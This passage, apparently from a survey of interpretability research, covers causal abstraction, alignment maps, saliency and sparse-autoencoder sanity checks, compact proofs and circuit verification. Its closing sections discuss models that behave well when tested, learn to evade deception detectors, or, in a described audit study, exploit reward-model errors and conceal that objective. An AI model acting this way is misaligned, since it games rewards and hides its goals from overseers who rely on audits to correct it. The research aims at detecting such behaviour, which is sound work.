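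Other conflicts come from a weak test. Call the two units in the second layer P and Q. One interpretation is that the output is 1 whenever P is off, and another is that it is 1 only when P is off and Q is on. A researcher can't distinguish these using ordinary inputs, because Q is always on when P is off, but could do so by copying an "off" value of Q into a run where P is off. Under the first interpretation, the output would stay at 1, and under the second it would change to 0. The circuit-first criteria do not include such a swap.

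The algorithm-first strategy includes swaps, but it still left several explanations for almost every network. Some of these may be compatible. Suppose a loan network computes "income and low debt" in one layer and copies the value into the next. Swapping either copy has the same effect, so both locations pass the test, and both are correct. Méloux and colleagues, however, count explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of a network.

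### When two interpretations are equivalent

These examples suggest asking for one class of equivalent interpretations instead of one interpretation. Méloux and colleagues already do this to a small extent by treating interpretations as the same if they differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

It is hard to decide how much two interpretations can differ and still count as equivalent. If they are equivalent whenever they predict the same outputs for all ordinary inputs, then all algorithms for XOR are equivalent. The algorithms of the two loan networks are also equivalent by this definition, although an engineer who wants to stop accepting guarantors has to treat those networks differently.

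A stricter definition counts two interpretations as equivalent only if they make the same predictions under every intervention in an agreed set. The two interpretations of P and Q are equivalent if the set contains only changes to the inputs, but not if it also contains swaps of Q. Anyone who claims that two interpretations differ therefore has to name an intervention on which their predictions differ. A network can have one correct interpretation relative to one set of interventions and several relative to a smaller set.

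If a test accepts every explanation, we can't defend the ones that pass by calling them equivalent. Two algorithms that make different predictions for the same swap are not equivalent, but both can pass if we translate the network's activations differently for each.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen for almost any pair of algorithms. Researchers usually allow an alignment map to re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates before matching them to an algorithm's variables. The theorem concerns maps that may do this in any way at all, as long as someone can reverse the change exactly. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs the task:

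- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one place left over in each layer.
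- The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption is the strongest. Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability 1 for untrained transformers, the usual design for language models, if rounding in the computer is ignored. It fails for the second loan network, so no translation of that network's hidden layer could recover the variable A, "income and low debt".

A small change to that network shows how the proof works. Suppose its hidden values vary slightly with the kind of applicant, such as 0.97 for one and 0.98 for another, instead of being exactly 0 or 1, and the network approves when both values are above 0.5. The eight kinds of applicant now produce eight different hidden states, although the network still never computes A.

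1. The map gives each hidden state two new coordinates, and each coordinate works as a serial number that identifies the applicant. A researcher treats one coordinate as A and reads its value from a list, which gives 1 for the two kinds of applicant with both an income and low debt and 0 for the other six.
2. The researcher copies that coordinate from a source applicant into the run for a base applicant. If the two applicants differ, the result is a pair of serial numbers that no real application produces.
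3. The map has to turn this pair back into hidden values. No real applicant uses the pair, so the map can assign it any unused hidden values. It assigns values above 0.5 in both units if the algorithm predicts approval, and other values if it predicts refusal.

All 64 swaps then agree with the algorithm, compared with 81% for the spare unit that computed A but had no effect. They all agree because the map contains the answer to every swap. For deeper networks, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and carries information forward in the unused activations. There are always enough of these, because there are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many inputs and swaps.

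### What trained maps achieved

The theorem shows that such maps exist but not that anyone could find them from limited examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the units as they are, the linear kind rotates or reflects a layer's activations, and the non-linear kind is a neural network whose operations can be reversed exactly.

One experiment used the task from *Causal Abstraction* of comparing two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the third layer. A researcher could have taken this as evidence of where the network makes the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer provided that evidence. The most complex map also achieved a fit of over 80% on a network with random parameters, which had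 learned nothing about the task.

The exception was an algorithm that stores the first object in a variable and computes everything else in a single step. Its score stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, since the network did seem to retain information about the first object.

Sutter and colleagues also tested a candidate algorithm on Pythia models, a public family of language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names recur. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The maps did somewhat worse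 on the two smallest models after training. On the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model showed no skill at the task until about training step 3,000.

A perfect score on an untrained model can't be evidence that the model uses the algorithm. The scores come from swaps held out for testing, so the maps had not merely memorised their training swaps. However, the score was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data.

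Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss variables that a network stores in non-linear form if they allow only linear maps, but they can confirm any algorithm if they allow any map. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better score. Probes raised the same difficulty earlier, because a probe can learn a concept itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise or reporting its complexity along with its accuracy, but Sutter and colleagues consider that debate unresolved.

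### The case for linear maps

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) replies to the theorem. Geiger also led the work on *Causal Abstraction* described earlier. One justification the paper discusses for linear maps is that other parts of a system can easily use information that is available as a weighted sum. A linear map is then more likely to find variables in a form that the network can use, whereas the eight-layer map could do much computation that the language model never does.

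Geiger and colleagues list linear findings for subjects including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and grammar. These findings show that linear maps often work, but all the studies assumed linearity, so they could not have found variables stored in other ways. There are exceptions in small networks. For example, some recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

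That claim depends on what counts as linear. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a non-linear representation, while Geiger and colleagues describe it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. Both groups agree about the circle, so more measurements would not settle the question. Researchers first have to specify which operations a "linear" map may use.

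Strictly limiting the maps rules out some algorithms, but it can leave more than one interpretation. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of the original units, without rotating anything, and still found thousands of explanations.

### Requiring the map to generalise

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a very permissive definition of implementation, under which a network implements an algorithm if any suitable map exists. They defend this definition on the grounds that a researcher can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They don't think every such claim of implementation, even if true, explains much.

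Their example is a circuit for the two-pair task that stores whether the first pair matches but computes the final answer directly from all four objects. A reversible change of variables turns this circuit into one that compares each pair separately and then compares the results. However, intervening on the translated variables may require rewriting how several parts of the original circuit compute their values. Geiger and colleagues share the intuition that a child who solved the task this way would not really be using the two-step algorithm. They attribute this intuition to the fact that people usually want an explanation to tell them what will happen in new cases. If the child has learned a general way of comparing pairs, it should also work when the objects are arrows pointing up or down.

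In one study, researchers used linear maps to locate a model's variables, then used those variables to predict how well the model would do on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the altered version changed the currency. The model tended to be right when it handled the new input with the algorithm it already used. An explanation that can predict this provides information about the model that people did not put into the map.

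Geiger and colleagues also point out that the maps in the theorem are complicated and contrived. Their further claim, that Sutter and colleagues could not learn these maps even with multi-layered reversible networks, is too broad. It is true for the algorithm that stayed around 50%, but the same kind of map scored nearly 100% in several other experiments.

The failure on new names supports their emphasis on generalisation, since a map that has memorised what to do for Juana and Kristi doesn't cover other names. But the maps passed on the held-out swaps, which were also new, so a requirement to generalise has to specify what must be new. Researchers also have to check that the network itself can handle the new cases. If it can't, a low score may reflect the network's limits rather than a fault in the map.

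### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues consider whether the uniqueness of an explanation matters. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network might use whichever explanation is convenient.

This is reasonable as long as the interpretations predict the same results for everything the person plans to do. In the XOR circuit, someone who only supplies ordinary inputs can ignore the disagreement about P and Q, but it matters to someone who plans to remove Q, because one interpretation predicts that the output will change and the other predicts that it won't.

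A test of usefulness for control also accepts too many interpretations if the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation. With the right map, a researcher can make an untrained language model behave as if it followed the naming algorithm. This controls the model's output but doesn't explain anything the model does without the researcher's intervention.

Méloux and colleagues suggest several stricter standards for people who want a unique explanation, though none is certain to leave only one. They see more promise in requiring researchers to justify whatever they leave out, and in testing each explanation against several criteria, than in choosing the circuit with the fewest parts. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and a difference of one unit seems a poor reason to reject an explanation.

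### What a guaranteed score adds

Interchange intervention accuracy is one measure of interventional fidelity, meaning how well an explanation predicts the effects of interventions. For the loan networks, anyone can check all 64 swaps. For a language model, researchers have to estimate the score from a sample, and they can attach a statistical guarantee to the estimate. If they draw n swaps independently, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with at least 95% confidence, the true score is within

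√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the measured one. This is about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 swaps and 1.4 points for 10,000. If one explanation scores 97% and a rival 93%, these ranges overlap with 1,000 swaps but not with 10,000. The inequality is cautious, though, and a more exact test would show that even with 1,000 swaps the difference is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling. The calculation assumes that the researchers settled on the map before drawing the sample.

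A guarantee like this helps compare explanations with different scores and reject claims based on too few swaps, but it can't decide between explanations that both have perfect scores. In the small XOR networks, researchers could test every combination of inputs, so there was no sampling error, and many mappings still passed. The guarantee also doesn't show whether a perfect score comes from the map or the network, so an untrained Pythia model with a perfect score would also receive a strong guarantee.

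The guarantee also covers only the kind of swap in the sample, so a score certified for one list of names does not extend to other names. And a high average does not rule out failure on a rare but important group of swaps, such as the 12 in the loan example that should change the decision.

### Evidence for a restriction

Any limit on which maps are allowed is a claim about how the network stores the variables it uses. A high score can't establish that claim because researchers calculate the score with those maps, so they need other evidence for it.

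One source is a comparison with cases where the answer should be no. Researchers can fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to untrained copies of the network and to algorithms they have good reason to think the network does not use. If the scores are still high, the maps are too flexible. The eight-layer maps fail this test. Linear maps do better, since their scores on the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly as its performance on the task improved. But Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map could sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of a task. They lean towards the linear hypothesis for this model, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

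Networks with a known algorithm would provide a more direct test. Researchers could build such networks by hand, as in *Causal Abstraction*, or use training methods that force a network to compute chosen variables. They would then check whether a restricted search finds the right algorithm and rejects the others. Networks trained in the ordinary way may store information differently, so researchers would also need evidence from those networks.

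For an ordinary trained network, the best available evidence is a successful prediction about something that was not used to fit the map. Researchers would fix the map and the algorithm, then predict the network's answers to new kinds of input, its mistakes, or the effects of further training. In the naming task, for example, they could fit a linear map with one set of names and use it to predict the results of swaps with another set that the model also handles correctly. If linear maps passed such tests across many tasks and more flexible maps did not, researchers would have a reason to prefer linear maps without first assuming linearity.

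## Can an interpretation show that a system is safe?

A linear map that predicts the results of swaps with new names is good evidence about how a language model handles names. But a developer who wants to release the model needs to conclude that it will not do certain things, even in situations nobody has tried. Formal verification supports this conclusion by proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated region. Inspection gives weaker assurance, because someone works out how the system operates and judges from this that the property probably holds. Persuasion requires only that the audience believe the claim.

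Suppose we want to prove that the corridor agent always reaches the coin. If the region includes only situations with the coin in cell 5, we can prove this for both the coin-seeking policy and the policy that always steps right. Neither proof covers a coin in cell 1. People have to choose the property and the region, and a proof doesn't show whether they chose well.

Inspection and persuasion are harder to tell apart, because the same picture can serve either purpose.

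### Saliency maps that ignored the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of saliency map on image networks. A map can help someone debug a network only if the map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues therefore destroyed what the network had learned and checked whether the maps changed. Before this, researchers had often judged the maps by how good they looked.

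One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The other shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, so the network could only guess on new images. If a method explains a medical scan the same way after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

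Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and its combination with Grad-CAM both failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers were random.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive stopped correlating with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers changed. The method multiplies gradients by the input's difference from a baseline, so the input's shape remains visible in the map. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced images that looked much like some of the maps.

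A similar method for loan decisions might highlight whichever favourable facts an applicant has, such as a guarantor. A guarantor is a plausible reason for approval, but the method would highlight it even if the network had random weights.

These tests check whether an explanation changes when the model changes completely, which is a minimal requirement for faithfulness. Failing them is a good reason not to use a method for debugging, but passing is only weak evidence that the method is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the network does with them.

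### The same checks on sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to sparse autoencoders, which they trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random parameters. A language model described each feature in words, and the score measured how well a language model could use the description to recognise where the feature was active.

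In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models. A control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random code scored near chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may be correct, because a random network still carries information about which words it received, and an autoencoder can recover that information. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, whereas features from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The usual score does not measure this difference.

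Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using features to edit facts in the model.

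The closest matches mostly came from a baseline that was only partly random. Its feature directions started at random but could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which allows a lot of learning. When the directions were fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training an autoencoder achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general.

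In their other experiment, which matters more for safety, they trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some active far more often than others. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequently active. If a network represents a dangerous goal that rarely becomes active, an autoencoder could account for much of the variation in the network's activations and still miss that goal.

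### Proving properties of a tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, described earlier, which distills a network's policy into a decision tree. They used a tree instead of inspecting the network because trees are much easier to verify. Each leaf covers a region of states defined by simple inequalities, and the policy follows one simple rule throughout that region. A solver can combine these rules with a mathematical description of the environment.

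They proved that the tree never loses at a simplified version of Pong. The proof shows that, from every state in a starting set, the paddle returns the ball and the game comes back to a state in the same set, so the argument repeats indefinitely. They also proved that a tree keeps a pole balanced on a cart when the pole starts close enough to upright, and that small changes in the state could not alter a tree's action in Atari Pong.

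These proofs apply to the trees, not to the networks they were copied from. One can prove that the coin-seeking agent's one-instruction tree never steps left, but the agent's network steps left when the coin is in cell 1. The proof supports a claim of safety only if the developer runs the tree in place of the network. The proof also depends on the description of the environment, which is exact for a simple game but only approximate for a real robot.

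This approach defines interpretability as a restriction on the form of a model, and it relies on being able to answer queries about trees with little computation. It doesn't require anyone to understand the tree.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate the network itself is. Anyone can prove this for a finite set of inputs by running the network on all of them, but someone who understands the network should be able to do it with less work. In the first loan network, for example, someone who has shown that the "guarantor" unit alone is enough for approval can cover all four applicants with a guarantor in one step and check the other four separately.

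A proof in their scheme has two parts. One is a program C that takes the network's weights and computes a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network M of the given design, this number never exceeds the true average score:

C(M) ≤ E[f(l, M(t))]

Here t is an input, l is the correct answer, and f is the score, which in these experiments is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation that C needs. A mechanistic explanation is better if it allows a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

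Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They inspected one network, then checked the others, and found that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. They turned this account into 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them.

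| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Parameters left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.31% |
| Use the mechanism to avoid checking all triples | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheaper approximation of the attention | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |

The second strategy relies on a mathematical property of these networks. If a network is right on all the relevant sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. The strategy cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five points.

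The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume that whatever the explanation omits takes its most harmful values. This is much stricter than the usual practice of replacing unexplained parts with zeros or averages. It also gives a way to grade how faithful an explanation is. Some proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, and even at the same proof length, their guarantees tended to be higher for networks where this was closer to true.

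The score has an advantage over interchange intervention accuracy. An alignment map that stores the answer to every swap can reach perfect accuracy, but a proof that used the map would be long because it would have to check every stored answer. But the score also partly reflects the skill of the proof's writer. A better method of combining two worst cases raised one guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation, although that method also relies on knowing that some parts of the network hardly vary.

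The guarantee concerns average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.31% allows errors on about 787,000 of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences. Such a guarantee would be enough for many purposes, but not for a claim that a system never does something.

### Attempts to scale the proofs

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to score any causal-mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested compact proofs on networks that perform the operations of mathematical groups. Earlier researchers claimed to have understood such networks, but the paper found structure they had missed and proved performance bounds for a large fraction of its networks. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the new explanation either, so the failed proofs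 were informative, unlike a high score that random networks also achieve.

Guarantees are harder to prove for larger networks because of what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. Each approximation leaves a small error, and if we don't know how the errors combine, we have to assume the worst case. When they separately approximated three of the matrices used to compute attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

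Someone also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. The proof limits the error layer by layer:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is the total error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an existing error, and tₗ is the new error from describing that layer through the features. If every layer could double an error, an error in the first layer could be about a thousand times larger ten layers later.

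The bounds are meaningful within a single layer, but for a whole language model the errors are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything. Part of the new error arises because several features influence the same neuron. The researchers added a penalty for this when training crosscoders for a model with 33 million parameters. They then simplified the explanation of the model's second layer by keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron. This preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% when the crosscoder was trained without the penalty.

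### Circuits with guarantees

Other researchers prove that a circuit matches its network, without proving how well the network performs. The usual evidence for a circuit comes from a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues, whose four kinds of minimal circuit appeared earlier, require agreement throughout a continuous region. A circuit C of a network G is input-robust if, for every input z in the region,

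‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is now a tolerance for the difference between their outputs. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit at the input and give the combined network to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in the region pushes the outputs further apart. They use a similar construction for patching, the replacement of activations outside the circuit, to prove that the circuit still works for a whole range of replacement values.

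They tested this on small image networks:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average time, sampling | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft on a taxiway) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Most of the sampled circuits matched the network on the sample but failed somewhere nearby. All the circuits from the provable method hold throughout the region, but this is less informative because the method requires it. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits.

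If a circuit's scores are proven to stay within δ of a network's throughout a region, and a developer proves that the circuit's score for a dangerous action stays more than δ below the level that would trigger it, then the network's score must also stay below that level throughout the region. VIPER's trees do not allow this conclusion. Hadad and colleagues prove only the match, so someone would still have to prove the property of the circuit, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

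Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with larger models but prove less about them. They ask whether an attention head in a language model keeps attending to the same word when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. Earlier researchers had identified two heads that detect repeated words in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. For a very small change, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head's behaviour on all 60 test sentences with a repeated name, but the other head's behaviour on only one of those sentences.

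This difference between the heads can't be seen from the original sentences alone. However, the certified changes are tiny. In the paper's calibration, even changes two to four times as large are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token replacement, so the certificate doesn't cover any other sentence that a user could type. For deeper layers, the calculation also relies on an error estimated from samples and enlarged by a safety factor. Such an estimate is strong evidence but not a proof, although Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 tests.

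Both projects use the mechanistic definition of interpretability and add a region to it. Neither requires that a person can follow the result.

### Rare failures and hidden objectives

Many of the measures described so far are averages, including δ-interpretability, interchange intervention accuracy and the guarantees from compact proofs. Averages suit a system whose mistakes are independent and do little harm. But researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry that a system could behave well almost always and cause great harm in a few situations that rarely or never occur in testing. It might even behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Better average behaviour would then not be evidence against a hidden objective.

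*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) sorts interpretability tools by what they would have to achieve. Best-case transparency means finding some things in a model that people can understand. Worst-case transparency means being able to check that a model contains nothing of a certain kind. An autoencoder that recovers a tenth of a network's features can provide best-case transparency but not worst-case transparency.

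Hubinger also distinguished inspecting a finished model from understanding how training shaped it. A deceptive model might make itself harder to inspect, so deception could be easier to detect in its early stages during training than afterwards. The most demanding requirement in his scheme is that a tool keeps working even when developers train a model on the tool's output. This is difficult because a model that loses reward whenever a detector finds deception can learn to avoid the detector instead of becoming honest.

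In a follow-up to their list of five goals, Kirk and colleagues asked how interpretability could help alignment. They separated questions that researchers need to answer once, such as whether training tends to produce deceptive models, from questions that come up repeatedly for new inputs, such as whether a particular action is deceptive. For the first kind, a tool can simply help researchers think, but for the second it may have to produce the answer automatically. They also suggested favouring work that would help the most promising plans for building aligned AI, and noted that little research dealt with reinforcement learning agents.

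### An unexpected shortcut in Pong

One of the clearest successes of inspection comes from such an agent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoBots, agents that extract the objects on the screen, compute relations between them, such as distances, and choose actions from these alone. When the researchers read the policy of an agent that played Pong well, they saw that it relied on the position of the opponent's paddle. Kohler and colleagues later repaired this fault, as mentioned earlier, by editing a program.

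The agent's score gave no sign of a problem. Hiding the opponent showed that the agent depended on it, and the researchers could correct this by removing the opponent from the concepts available to the agent.

The result relied on the definition of interpretability as a restriction on form, and on concepts that people already had. Researchers formed a hypothesis by reading the policy and confirmed it by changing the game. Lipton's account of the pneumonia model gave reason to expect this kind of discovery. But the agent may not have had a wrong goal, since it may have been trying to win all along with an unreliable cue. Finding one such shortcut also doesn't show that there are no others.

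### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

For language models, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested inspection under controlled conditions. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models grade answers during training and can have exploitable errors. The training texts included invented documents describing such errors, for example a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers rewarded the model for exploiting some of these errors, and it then exploited others that they had never rewarded. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

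Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke unusual behaviour. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

This supports giving auditors more access, but four teams are too few to measure how much it helps. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The data were also unusually revealing, because they contained documents about the errors the model exploited. In Casper's invented story about mislabelled photographs, from *EIS II*, the simple method that works is also to examine the training data, which include few Black people.

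AuditBench and Pando, the 2026 successors described earlier, tested AI investigators instead of human teams. In AuditBench, giving the target model varied openings to continue helped more than sparse autoencoders did, even though it requires no understanding of the model's internals. Pando found a small benefit from gradients. These results give no reason to expect that access to a model's internals will always be decisive. Both studies rely mainly on the view of interpretability as whatever serves a stated purpose, since an auditor can use any method to name the hidden behaviour.

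An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because it may have missed something. The fourth team in the 2025 experiment, for example, would have had nothing to report about a model that did have a hidden objective. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and that the audit produces no false positives. If it finds 58% of hidden behaviours, the rate in AuditBench with varied openings, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. At the 35.5% rate for ordinary chat, the chance falls to about 6.7%. Both figures assume that real hidden behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones, and nobody knows whether they are.

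### What a definition would have to include

A definition of interpretability can support a claim of safety only if it specifies which property an explanation establishes and in which situations. Definitions based on human understanding generally do not specify either.

The definition would also have to account for what an explanation omits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be causal and falsifiable, but an explanation can meet both conditions by correctly describing one circuit while missing another that is active only in rare cases. Compact proofs assume the worst case for the omitted part, and Hadad and colleagues limit its effect to δ. Both approaches make it possible to state what an incomplete explanation guarantees, though so far only for small networks or small regions.

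A verifier can check only properties that someone has written down, and stricter mathematics can't remove that limit. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability when they can't write down everything they want from a system. For example, no one has a formal statement of "this model does not deceive its users" that a solver could test. Inspecting a system can sometimes help people write such a statement. No one had reason to ask whether the Pong agent's actions depended on the opponent's paddle until someone read its policy. After that, "the action never changes when only the opponent moves" became a property that a solver could check for a decision tree.
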